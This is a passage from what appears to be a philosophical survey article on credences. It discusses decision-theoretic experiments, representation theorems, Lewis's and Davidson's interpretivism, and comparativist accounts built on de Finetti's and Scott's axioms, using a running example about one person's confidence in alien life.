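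Both results are evidence against the claim that people maximise expected utility, but not against the existence of credences. The experimenters told the choosers the chances, and the choosers seem to have combined them badly or by a rule other than expected utility. Neth points out in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* that people with Allais's preferences presumably use their credences to decide which lottery is better.

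In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can choose one bet over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected. The bets in each pair had similar expected payoffs, but one offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Subjects chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 subjects, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet.

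The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that such reversals would disappear if the experiment was done properly. In 1979 they repeated it with one group playing for real money. In one pair of bets, the first gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 (and otherwise losing $1), and the second gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 (and otherwise losing $1.50). Their expected payoffs are $3.86 and $3.85. When subjects chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher more than half the time, and real money did not make this rarer.

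Suppose Mira chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If each bet is exactly as good to her as its price, her preferences are circular. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot is as good to her as $5, $5 is better than $4, and $4 is as good as the safer bet. Meacham and Weisberg take preference reversals like this to suggest that people habitually violate transitivity. But the price she states for a bet may not be the sum she finds as good as the bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little.

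Since the experimenters again stated the chances, the reversals do not count against credences, though they are another reason not to identify credences with prices. The reversals are more of a problem for utilities. If Mira's choices and prices put two options in opposite orders, it is unclear which order her utilities should follow. She would presumably rank the bed above the floor in both her choices and her prices.

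### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's examples from 1961 bear more directly on credence. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. Most people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black. But they would rather win it if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. If people bet on whichever event they think more probable, the first preference requires that P(red) > P(black). The second requires that

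P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and so P(black) > P(red). No probability function satisfies both. Nor can unusual utilities for money explain the choices, because every bet offers the same prize. Ellsberg reported how people answered informally, without a controlled experiment, but later experimenters have found the same pattern many times.

People who choose this way may have no additive credences about the urn. Or they may have a credence of 1/3 in each colour and dislike bets whose chances they do not know. Their choices fit both explanations. A constructivist who requires a probability function has to say that these people have no credences about the colours. But someone who distinguishes credences from preferences can conclude that their choices are a poor guide to their confidence.

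Another of Ellsberg's examples is closer to Mira's case. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the first urn. Suppose Mira treats alien life like the second urn. She would rather have the bed depend on a fair coin than on either the existence or the absence of alien life. If we infer her credences by comparing these gambles with the coin, her credence that alien life exists and her credence that it does not are both below 0.5.

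She might still prefer "bed if alien life, floor if not" to the reverse. That preference seems a better guide to which possibility she finds more likely, because she doesn't know the chances in either gamble, and any dislike of unknown chances should count about equally against both.

### Paying people to state a probability

Economists often just ask people for a probability, and reward them in a way that should make honesty the best policy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a popular reward scheme, the binarized scoring rule. They told students the chance that a red urn rather than a blue one would be selected, and asked them to report how likely the red urn was. A student who reported the probability q won $8 with a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the true chance of red is 0.8,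 an honest report wins with an overall chance of

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84.

A report of 0.7 has a 0.83 chance of winning, and a report of 0.5 has a 0.75 chance. An honest report therefore gives the best chance of winning, but a small departure from it lowers that chance very little.

The experimenters told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. When they also showed students the chances of winning for each report, 41.5% of reports differed from the probability the students had just read. When they left out these figures, only 21.7% did. Another group learned about the incentives gradually from feedback, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Students who saw the figures from the start tended to err towards 0.5. One explained that a report of 50–50 gave a 75% chance of the prize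 whichever urn was selected.

These results count against the reward scheme, not against credences. The students all had the same information about the urns. If a credence consisted in the report someone gives under this scheme, learning how the prizes work would have changed many students' opinions about which urn was likely. It is much more plausible that they knew the probability and had a reason to report something else.

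Reports were also more reliable about which side of 0.5 the true chance was on than about its exact value. When the true chance was 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.8, students who saw the figures misreported it 52.8% of the time, but only 7.2% of their reports were on the wrong side of 0.5. Other reports were exactly 0.5, however, and students would presumably have mistaken the side more often if the true chance had been 0.55.

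Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias towards the centre using the original data. Better incentives may not remove this bias, since Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a similar one in an experiment where they could rule out faulty incentives and hedging as causes. They suggest that people may simply tend to report values near the middle of a range.

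Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized scoring rule with two alternatives. In one, people state a probability and get no reward for accuracy. In the other, the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which is closer to betting, people state what chance of winning a lottery would be as good as a bet on the event. The results suggest that the theoretical advantages of the reward schemes do not always produce better data. So we may sometimes learn as much about Mira's credence by asking her as by offering her a bet.

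### Neth's theorem for partly irrational agents

Allais's problem and Birnbaum and Navarrete's both involve lotteries with three possible outcomes. Neth shows that we can derive a probability function from preferences between gambles with only two. He keeps Savage's definition, on which Mira considers alien life more probable than rain if she would rather have the bed depend on alien life. He also keeps Savage's conditions that she prefers some outcome to another and that changing the prizes does not change which event she bets on. But he replaces the complete ranking of all acts and the sure-thing principle with three weaker conditions:

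- Mira can rank all gambles that offer the same two prizes, and this ranking is not circular.
- She likes the bed for certain at least as much as any gamble between the bed and the floor, and likes any such gamble at least as much as the floor for certain.
- If she would rather bet on one event than another, adding the same further way of winning to both bets does not change this, provided it cannot occur together with either event.

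Neth proves that all five conditions hold if and only if Mira's comparisons of probability, as Savage defines them, obey de Finetti's rules for comparative probability. To get numerical probabilities, he follows Savage in assuming that Mira can divide the possibilities as finely as she likes and in comparing alien life with larger and larger lotteries.

None of this requires her to maximise expected utility. She can have Allais's preferences, choose the worse of Birnbaum and Navarrete's lotteries, or be unable to compare a career as a doctor with one as a rock star. This makes advice useful again, because we can find out her credences from simple gambles and use them to criticise her other choices. Neth's example is a woman who would rather win $1 if a ball is red than if it is black, so she must consider red more probable. If each bet also pays $2 for yellow, we can advise her to choose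 the one that pays $1 for red, even if she was inclined to choose the other.

But the theorem does not cover people who choose as Ellsberg described. They would rather bet on red than on black, but reverse this preference when yellow also wins, which violates the last condition on the list. Someone who prefers a gamble to its best prize because she enjoys the thrill violates the condition before it. Neth thinks such a person probably has credences, though they may be hard to determine from her preferences. He also admits that dividing the possibilities so finely requires infinitely many states, and treats this as a condition for measuring a precise credence, not for having opinions. Because he uses Savage's framework, his theorem also does not cover Mira's own acts. Elliott considers this a significant difficulty for attempts to characterise credences in terms of preferences.

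### Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents

Elliott also applies the conditions only to Mira's preferences among outcomes and simple two-outcome gambles, but he allows a different kind of irrationality. Neth represents propositions as sets of states, so logically equivalent propositions are the same set and must have the same credence. In Elliott's theorem, Mira can have different credences in two equivalent propositions if she doesn't notice that they are equivalent. She can also be less than certain of a logical truth.

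Her credences in a proposition and its negation must still sum to 1, as in Elliott's version of Ramsey's method, so "above 0.5" keeps its meaning.

In return, Elliott needs stronger assumptions about how Mira values gambles. She must be able to rank all the gambles in question, which he calls quite a strong requirement, and she must maximise expected utility for them. We also have to know in advance which propositions she has credences in.

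The two theorems differ when Mira is cautious. Suppose her credence in alien life is 0.6 and her risk function squares each credence, so she values the gamble on alien life at 0.36 and the gamble on its absence at 0.16. Neth's method gives the right credence, 0.6, because she also values a gamble on 60 of 100 tickets at 0.36, so she treats alien life as exactly as probable as winning with 60 tickets. Ramsey's formula, which Elliott uses, gives a credence in alien life of 0.36 from the first gamble and (0.16 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.84 from the second. Elliott's conditions exclude this inconsistency, so he would have to ask what Mira would prefer if she were neutral about risk.

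Neth objects that Elliott's theorem does not explain how partly irrational agents can have subjective probabilities, because the credences it assigns need not form a probability function. This objection does not prevent us from saying that Mira's credence is above 0.5.

### "Above 0.5" without an exact number

Mira might be unable to say whether alien life is more probable than winning with 74 of 100 tickets. She might also have Allais's preferences and name unreliable prices for bets. She could still pass the gamble test. The test doesn't require her to maximise expected utility, as long as she wants the bed equally in either case and bets on the possibility she finds more likely. It also doesn't require a fine division of possibilities or a complete ranking of her options. If she passes, then given additivity her credence must be above 0.5, but it could be 0.51, 0.75 or 0.99.

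We need her preference to stay the same whatever the prize, so it would be sensible to try several prizes and to let her choose between gambles instead of naming prices.

Even a stable preference can mislead us about Mira's credence. If alien life would double the value of every prize for her, Neth's method, like Savage's, gives her a credence of about 0.57 when it is 0.4. We would have to look beyond her preferences among these gambles to find the mistake. Following David Christensen, Meacham and Weisberg note that beliefs are also connected with fear, anger, perception and memory. Elliott adds that an account based only on preferences neglects how credences respond to evidence and reasoning. If Mira has read several arguments that life is extremely rare, found them convincing, and would be astonished by its discovery, we have good reason to think her credence is 0.4, whatever she would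 rather have the bed depend on.

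## The view that credences and utilities belong to the best interpretation of an agent

Interpretivists think that Mira's credences and utilities are the ones that the best overall interpretation assigns to her. What she has read, and how she would react to new evidence, partly make it true that she has a given credence. Her preferences also matter, but they don't have to determine her credences and utilities on their own.

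David Lewis gave the best-known statement of this approach in *Radical interpretation* (1974). He imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system: how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The problem is to derive from this what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis used the interpreter to dramatise a question about grounding, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and not to propose a method for psychologists. He assumed that two people alike in all these physical respects cannot differ in their beliefs or desires.

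Lewis looked for the answer in our common-sense theory of persons, which consists of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to perception, to behaviour and to one another. He thought that a person's system of beliefs and desires must, by definition, more or less fit these platitudes. The claim that human beings have such systems is empirical, but Lewis considered it so well confirmed that we take it for granted.

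### Lewis's constraints

Lewis listed six constraints but allowed that some might be redundant and others missing. An agent's credences and utilities depend mainly on two of them.

Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give his actual behaviour at a given time at least as high an expected utility as any other behaviour possible for him then. Lewis used "behaviour" to mean bodily movements. That Karl's fingers follow a certain path counts as behaviour in this sense, but that he signs a cheque does not, because signing a cheque involves an intention.

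Under the Principle of Charity, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis preferred a version that allows for differences in experience over a crude one that gives Karl our own opinions. On Lewis's version, some common way of learning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs given our experiences, and to roughly Karl's given his. Similarly, some common set of basic values should yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's given his. If Mira had grown up among people who constantly reported visits from aliens, we would have to give her a high credence in alien life to be charitable, even if we thought the reports were false.

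The other four constraints concern language. The sentences of Karl's language should have meanings on which he and his neighbours generally try to speak truly and expect the same of each other. A finite and reasonably simple set of rules should generate these meanings. What he could be brought to say should normally be what he believes. Finally, his degree of belief in something should be the same whether we express it in his language or in ours.

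### Mira's evidence and Mira's desires

Two interpretations of Mira fit her preferences among gambles on alien life. On one, her credence in alien life is 0.4, and she cares twice as much about where she sleeps if alien life exists as she does if it doesn't. On the other, her credence is about 0.57, and she cares equally about where she sleeps in either case.

We cannot decide between the two interpretations of Mira by considering what she would do if she learned more. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, emphasises that such dispositions were central to Lewis's later work. Karl, for example, may fear clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose, even if he never sees one. In Mira's case, suppose a telescope produces a reading that is twice as probable if there is alien life. Her credence would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57 on the first interpretation, and from 0.57 to about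 0.73 on the second. On both, "bed if alien life, floor if not" would now be worth 2⅔ times as much as the reverse gamble. The gambles will compare the same way on both interpretations after any evidence, provided the evidence supports alien life equally strongly on both.

However, they differ on Mira's initial credence. Suppose everything she has read so far is one and a half times as probable if there is no alien life as if there is. If her credence in alien life is now 0.4, it was 0.5 before she read anything. If it is now 0.57, it was about 0.67. So if a sensible person would start at about even odds, charity about her beliefs favours 0.4.

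Charity about Mira's desires instead favours 0.57, unless she has some further reason to care. Lewis later wrote that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Caring twice as much about a mattress because there are microbes in another galaxy is less bizarre, though still odd. But suppose she works at an observatory that will announce tomorrow whether there is alien life, and a discovery would mean a long day's work for which she needs her sleep. Then the desire is sensible, and 0.4 is the better interpretation on both counts. If she has no such reason but her reading supported alien life, 0.57 is better on both counts.

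In the remaining case, where her evidence favours 0.4 but her desire would be unexplained, we have to weigh these considerations against each other, and Lewis gave no rule for doing so. Charity excludes extreme alternatives more clearly. For example, a credence of 0.01 would require Mira to have started at about 0.015 and to care 132 times as much about her comfort if alien life exists as she does if it doesn't exist. So interpretivism does better than a theory based only on preferences, because it excludes some assignments that fit her preferences perfectly. Whether it can also exclude one of two moderate credences on either side of 0.5 depends on how definite our standards of reasonable belief and desire are.

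### Davidson's joint account

Donald Davidson, whose work prompted Lewis's paper, wanted to solve for beliefs and meanings together. Suppose Mira accepts some sentence of a language we don't understand. She believes that there is life beyond Earth and that there are many stars, and the sentence might mean either. We need to know what the sentence means to tell which belief it expresses, but we also need to know what she believes to work out what it means. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, compares this problem with decision theory, where a choice likewise depends on two unknowns. Harnay and Rème, in *Davidson*, trace his interest in the comparison to experiments on decisions at Stanford in the 1950s. One problem was that wording affected people's choices, which suggests that we cannot study what someone prefers separately from how she understands the options.

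Davidson later proposed a procedure that covers desires as well. We first observe which sentences Mira would rather have true, without knowing what they mean. The pattern of these preferences is supposed to show which of her words means "not both", and we can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of it. We then use a version of Jeffrey's decision theory, with sentences in place of propositions, to work out how confident she is in each sentence. Finally, we interpret her language so that the sentences she holds true are, as far as possible, true.

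Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, points out a technical difficulty with this procedure, which is that the theorem for Jeffrey's theory requires more propositions than any language has sentences. Another difficulty concerns the threshold of 0.5, because many different probability functions can represent the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose one function gives Mira a credence of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, and a second function reverses the numbers. If she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above about 0.5, then she holds the first sentence true according to one function and the second sentence true according to the other. We would then interpret her words differently depending on which function we used. On Davidson's account, therefore, if nothing settles whether her credence is above 0.5, what she means may also be unsettled.

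### Absurd beliefs that make sense of everything

An interpretation can make all of someone's behaviour rational by giving her absurd beliefs. Robert Williams describes an agent who is always certain that the only thing she can do is whatever she actually does. Since she never believes she has an alternative, she always does the best she thinks she can. If we had only the Rationalization Principle, we could interpret anyone this way. Elliott replies that we would not expect these beliefs of someone who started with reasonable opinions and revised them in response to ordinary experience. Mira, for example, has presumably had plenty of evidence that she could have stayed on the sofa.

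But other absurd interpretations fit both a person's evidence and her behaviour. Lewis sketched an argument for this in 1983, and Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives a worked example with three possible worlds. A version with two shows how it affects Mira. Suppose the only alien life in question is so far away that it will never make a difference to anything she experiences or does. For any course her life might take, there is then a possible world in which she leads that life and there are distant aliens, and another in which she leads it and there are none. Here are two interpretations of her attitude to one such pair of worlds, with each credence conditional on her leading that life:

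| | Credence in aliens | Utility with aliens | Credence in no aliens | Utility without aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Second interpretation | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 5 |

The expected utility of that life is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on the first interpretation, and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 on the second. We can do the same for every other course her life might take, without changing her credence that it will take that course. What Mira should do and how she should respond to evidence will then always be the same on both interpretations. But on the first she is confident that there are distant aliens, and on the second she doubts it.

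Ramsey's gambles would distinguish these interpretations, because "bed if distant aliens, floor if not" is better than the reverse only on the first interpretation. But nobody could offer Mira such a gamble, because the aliens do not affect the course of her life, including where she sleeps. If she ranks these gambles in her mind, that ranking is another mental fact that the interpreter has to derive.

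Williams (2016), in *Representational scepticism*, raises a more dramatic version, which he calls the bubble puzzle. On a bubble interpretation, Mira has almost no confidence in anything outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care what happens beyond them. She still thinks there is a bed in front of her and wants to sleep in it, so her behaviour makes sense. But her credence in life beyond Earth would be close to zero, even if she seemed to talk about it with conviction.

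Bubble beliefs can be consistent, so requiring consistency doesn't exclude them. Lewis would exclude them as unreasonable. Williams gives reasonableness a larger role, and holds that the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent responds best to her reasons for belief and action. What Mira sees gives her good reason to think that the world continues beyond the horizon, so an interpretation on which she doubts this is worse. We may also be able to resist the puzzle at an earlier stage. If Mira's perceptions already represent distances, and she can combine and extend what they represent, she can think about something twice as far away as anything she can see. This would explain how she can think about remote places, but not why she counts as confident that there is something there.

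On a rival view of what makes an interpretation good, the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which she is best disposed to know (Siantonas 2023). This seems to give us a reason to reject bubble beliefs, since someone who doubts everything beyond her surroundings is poorly placed to know anything about what lies beyond them. It is less clear how the view would help with Mira's credence in alien life, because she isn't in a position to know whether alien life exists, whichever credence we assign her.

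### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's argument

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that decision theory cannot do what interpretivists need. They think interpretivists who hold that there are facts about what an agent believes, and that physical facts determine them, must show that the physical facts, together with constraints we can know without further observation, exclude every incorrect interpretation. The interpretation may be indeterminate only where the agent's attitudes are. To avoid circularity, the account also can't rely on mental facts that it leaves unexplained.

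They then argue that decision theory has to come first. We can't apply charity to Mira's beliefs until we know her evidence and how confident she was before she received it, and both are already facts about her mind. We also need to know some of her beliefs before we can apply Lewis's principles about language. Her bodily movements, however, might reveal her preferences, and a representation theorem might then give us her credences and utilities.

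A suitable theorem would need conditions that ordinary people satisfy. It would have to start from information that a physical description could provide, and its result would have to exclude all the wrong interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem does all of this:

- Jeffrey's theorem leaves too many interpretations, since Mira's preferences needn't determine which of two propositions she finds more likely.
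- Savage's theorem requires preferences about impossible acts. Even a weaker version would need an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. The theorist also chooses how to describe the acts and states, and Mira may not think of them in that way.
- Joyce's theorem adds comparisons of confidence, which we can't infer from preferences.
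- Richard Bradley's theorem adds preferences between conditionals. We can let Mira choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer. But no choice would reveal whether she prefers "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" to "if it's beef, there will be beer".

They consider the prospects for a better theorem bleak, though they don't claim that one is impossible. Theorems with weak conditions tend to leave credences undetermined, and theorems with strong conditions tend not to apply to ordinary people.

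Elliott rejects the assumption that preferences alone must determine credences. On his reading of Lewis, Karl's preferences only have to be consistent with some reasonable set of credences and utilities. If several sets fit, facts about Karl's evidence and about which desires are intelligible can select among them. Savage's conditions require much more, because he wanted preferences alone to yield a unique answer.

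Elliott also doubts that we could infer Karl's preferences from his choices without considering his evidence, because a change in his options can change his beliefs. Suppose Karl is cycling towards another cyclist and ranks stopping last among his options. If he then discovers that he can't change lanes, he might conclude that the other cyclist can't either, and so stop.

As for circularity, Elliott denies that the interpreter has to identify Mira's evidence before her beliefs. If round objects normally cause a certain state in people, that state is a good candidate for being the experience of seeing something round, but it should also cause the right beliefs and behaviour. On this view, we identify experiences, beliefs and desires together, by how well an assignment of all three fits all of a person's inputs and behaviour. Other interpretivists proceed in stages. Williams wants to settle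 what an agent perceives and what her options are before assigning beliefs and desires. Adam Pautz would allow the interpreter to know what her experiences are like. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that knowing this still wouldn't reveal how confident she was before she had them.

Elliott's reply seems to succeed against the claim that interpretivism depends on representation theorems. If we can solve for everything together, we don't need preferences to settle the matter first. But the reply relies much more on charity, a constraint that nobody has stated precisely. Lewis himself said that he offered "not analyses, but a recipe for analyses". When we compared 0.4 with 0.57, we had to guess where a reasonable person would start, and we couldn't have worked that out from a theorem about preferences. So Hattiangadi and Stefánsson can fairly say that interpretivists haven't shown that the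 physical facts determine Mira's credence, although their argument doesn't prove that the facts fail to determine it.

### Whose standards

Charity seems to make Mira's credence depend on her interpreters. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would interpret the same woman in three different ways. A sceptical astronomer might conclude that Mira's credence is 0.4 and an enthusiast that it is 0.57, and it would be strange if both were right. Lewis admitted that charity relies on our own opinion of what people ought to believe, but asked whether we would do better to use an opinion we don't hold.

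His better answer is that the standards belong to a theory of persons that everyone shares, not to any particular interpreter. If the astronomer and the enthusiast mean the same thing by "belief", they must apply the same standards to Mira, and at least one of them has made a mistake. But this common-sense theory may be too vague to settle whether a reasonable person would start with a credence of 0.5 or 0.67 in alien life.

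Williams appeals instead to facts about which beliefs are justified by which evidence. These facts needn't depend on anyone's opinion, and they may be more precise than common sense. But then what Mira ought to believe helps determine what she does believe. She could still have a credence that her evidence doesn't support, though we could no longer explain her credence entirely in terms of non-evaluative facts about her.

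Davidson gave interpreters a more fundamental place. According to Kirk Ludwig, Davidson was convinced that we must understand meaning from a third-person point of view because language is essentially public. Daniel Dennett went further. He thought that we project beliefs and desires onto a physical system when we adopt what he called the intentional stance. These versions have less trouble with interpreters who disagree, but they make it harder to say that Mira has a credence in alien life whether or not anyone is interested in her.

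### Strange and irrational minds

If the best interpretation of someone were always the one that made them as rational as possible, interpretivism would leave too little room for ordinary mistakes. We could not attribute to Mira credences of 0.6 in alien life and 0.7 in its absence if a more rational interpretation of her were available. Many philosophers attribute to Lewis the view that the most rational interpretation is best, but Elliott argues that they have misread him. It is part of common sense that people make mistakes, so an interpretation can attribute too much rationality to them. Lewis thought we should expect people to be roughly rational, not perfectly so.

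Charity doesn't rule out every strange desire either. In Lewis's later work, as Elliott presents it, the main requirement is that an interpretation fit the causes and effects of a person's states. Standards of reasonableness mostly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. If someone kept seeking out saucers of mud, gave up other things to get them, and kept doing so whatever he learned about mud, we might have to accept that he wanted mud. Charity does more to rule out strange attitudes that never show in behaviour.

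The charitable interpretation may assign Mira the wrong credence. Suppose she really does have the unexplained desire for more comfort in an inhabited universe, her credence really is 0.4, and her evidence doesn't favour 0.4 over 0.57. If we consider her in isolation, the charitable interpretation gives her a credence of 0.57.

Lewis later changed his account in a way that would help. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) called his original problem "unduly individualistic" and compared Karl to a defective mass-produced calculator. In working calculators of the same model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in a particular register because of what that state causes. A defective calculator in the same state also has that number in that register, although the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Likewise, Karl might believe that he is a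 fool because he is in a state that amounts to this belief in most people, even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include it. So if Mira is in the state that normally goes with doubt about alien life in humans, she doubts it, whatever her unusual desires lead her to choose.

Lewis held that a belief can fail to play its usual role only in exceptional cases, since a state that seldom played that role in anyone would not be that belief. He also regarded beliefs and desires as real inner states that cause behaviour, so Elliott questions how useful it is to call him an interpretivist. With this change, the interpreter first finds out which inner states in human beings are which beliefs and desires, and then which of those states Mira is in.

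Two ways of interpreting human beings might still be equally good. Lewis hoped this would be rare, and thought that if very different interpretations both seemed perfect, we had probably overlooked a constraint. But if they did tie, a person's attitudes would be indeterminate wherever the interpretations differed, so there might be no fact about whether Mira's credence is above 0.5. Davidson sometimes suggested that such differences are harmless, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But switching between the two scales never changes which of two days was hotter, whereas switching from an interpretation that gives Mira a credence of 0.4 to one that gives her 0.57 changes whether she thinks alien life is more likely than not.

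## The view that comparisons of confidence come first

If Mira thinks alien life is more likely than not, she is more confident that it exists than that it doesn't. We can describe this comparison without numbers. Comparativists think such comparisons are more basic than credences. On their view, Mira believes things as strongly as she does in virtue of being more confident in some propositions than in others, and her credences are only numbers we use to represent the resulting order.

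People often say they are more confident in one thing than another, but they seldom attach a number to either. Mira can be more confident that there is alien life than that it will snow tomorrow, even if she would be guessing if asked for percentages. Konek adds in *Comparative Probabilities* that comparisons allow her to have no opinion about which of two propositions is more likely, whereas precise credences in both would commit her to an answer.

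If an agent is more confident that alien life exists than that it doesn't, that is also enough to put her credence in alien life above 0.5, given additivity and a value of 1 for certainty. Constructivists have to derive this comparison from her preferences, and interpretivists have to weigh her evidence against her desires. Joyce used comparisons of confidence to exclude some of the probability functions that fit an agent's preferences. Comparativists go further and use comparisons to explain what credences are.

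### De Finetti's axioms

In the 1930s, de Finetti stated conditions for an ordering of propositions by confidence. In Konek's version there are five:

- Mira is more confident in a logical truth than in a contradiction.
- She is at least as confident in any proposition as in a contradiction.
- If she is at least as confident in X as in Y, and at least as confident in Y as in Z, then she is at least as confident in X as in Z.
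- Of any two propositions, she is at least as confident in one as in the other.
- If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she is at least as confident in X as in Y if and only if she is at least as confident in "X or Z" as in "Y or Z".

The last condition is the counterpart of additivity. If Mira meets it, she can't be more confident in alien life than in heads on a fair coin and also more confident in no alien life than in heads. If she is more confident in alien life than in heads, we can remove the case they share, alien life with heads, and she must be more confident in alien life with tails than in no alien life with heads. If we then add the case of no alien life with tails to both, she must be more confident in tails than in no alien life. Since she finds heads and tails equally probable, she must also be more confident in heads than in no alien life.

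A probability function fits Mira's ordering if she is at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when the function gives X at least as high a number. De Finetti conjectured that some probability function fits every ordering that meets his conditions. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this with an example that has five states, a to e. Suppose there is alien life in a, c and d, but not in b and e, and Mira makes these four comparisons:

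| More confident in | Than in |
|---|---|
| d | a or c |
| b or c | a or d |
| a or e | c or d |
| a, c or d (alien life) | b or e (no alien life) |

If a probability function p fits the first three rows, then

p(d) > p(a) + p(c),

p(b) + p(c) > p(a) + p(d),

p(a) + p(e) > p(c) + p(d).

When we add these up and cancel what appears on both sides, we get p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d). This contradicts the fourth row, so no probability function fits all four.

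Yet de Finetti's conditions allow all four comparisons. We can first order sets of states by probability, giving a to e probabilities of 2/41, 6/41, 7/41, 10/41 and 16/41. This ordering agrees with the first three rows, but gives alien life 19/41 and its absence 22/41. No other set of states has a probability between these two or equal to either, so we can swap their places without making the ordering circular. The swap also satisfies the fifth condition, because alien life and its absence share no state that we could remove and together leave out no state that we could add. The new ordering therefore meets all five conditions. In it, Mira is more confident in alien life than in its absence, although every probability function that fits her other comparisons puts alien life below 0.5.

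The logician Dana Scott found a stronger condition that excludes such cases. Suppose two lists of propositions have the same length and must contain equally many truths. Scott's condition is that an agent can't be at least as confident in every item on the first list as in its counterpart on the second, and more confident in at least one. Mira violates this condition. Whichever state is actual, the left and right columns of the table contain equally many true propositions (two each in a, c and d, and one each in b and e), but she is more confident in every proposition on the left than in the one opposite it. In 1964, Scott proved that for a finite number of propositions, his condition and de Finetti's first, second and fourth hold if and only if some probability function fits the agent's comparisons.

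Konek explains the proof with gambles. For each row of the table, imagine a gamble that pays 1 if the proposition on the left is true and costs 1 if the proposition on the right is true. A probability function that fits Mira's ordering has to give each gamble a positive expected value. But the four gambles together pay 0 in every state, so no probability function can do this. Scott used a theorem of geometry to show that if an ordering never produces a conflict of this kind, some probability function fits it.

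### What the order leaves open

Even when some probability function fits Mira's ordering, many others may fit it too. Suppose she distinguishes three states, and consider two probability functions:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| No alien life | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Only microbes | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Intelligent alien life | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Both functions rank all combinations of these states in the same order. Both give no alien life a probability below 0.5, but only one gives it a probability above 0.42. The order is compatible with any probability of no alien life between 1/3 and 1/2, so Mira's credence in alien life could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3.

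We can narrow the range by adding coin tosses to the propositions she compares. Suppose she is equally confident in each of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses. If she is more confident that there is no alien life than that one of seven particular sequences will come up, her credence in no alien life is above 7/16, or 0.4375. This excludes the second function. If she is less confident of it than that one of the seven will come up, but more confident than that one of six will, her credence is between 0.375 and 0.4375, which excludes the first. A fifth toss could then settle whether her credence is above 0.42. For example, if she is less confident that there is no alien life than that one of 13 of the 32 five-toss sequences will come up, her credence is below 0.407.

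Each further toss halves the range, and ten tosses reduce it to less than 0.001. This resembles Savage's comparison with larger and larger lotteries, except that Mira compares her confidence in propositions instead of choosing between gambles. She also doesn't need to start with a credence of 1/16 in each sequence. Ramsey once suggested that believing something to the extent 2/3 means believing it as strongly as "P or Q", when one finds P, Q and R equally likely and knows that exactly one is true. The coin sequences are also equally likely alternatives, so we can assign the fractions after she has made the comparisons.

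### Twice as confident

Comparativists also have to explain ratios. Before someone rolls a die, Mira seems to be five times as confident that it will show at least two as that it will show a one. Since squaring the numbers that represent her confidence would keep their order but change this ratio, one might conclude that an ordering of confidence cannot contain information about ratios.

Elliott is not a comparativist, but he rejects this argument in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*. The order of lengths doesn't determine their ratios either, but one rod is five times as long as another if it is exactly as long as five duplicates of the shorter rod laid end to end. Stefánsson has defended the same explanation for confidence. The propositions that the die will show two, three, four, five and six are mutually incompatible, and Mira is as confident in each as in its showing one.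 Their disjunction, that it will show at least two, is therefore five times as probable for her as its showing one. To ensure there are always enough duplicates, Stefánsson assumes that for any two propositions Mira doesn't rule out, she can divide the possibilities into equally probable parts, so that each proposition is exactly as probable as some number of those parts.

Elliott objects that Mira might have meaningful ratios without having the duplicates. Suppose she knows almost everything, and only two possible worlds are left that she might be in. She is much more confident that she is in the first, while a friend with the same two possibilities left is only slightly more confident in it. Their orderings are identical, and neither has any duplicates with which to measure the difference. Comparativists could reply that there is no difference, and that "much more confident" is misleading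 here in the same way as calling 30 °C "twice as hot" as 15 °C.

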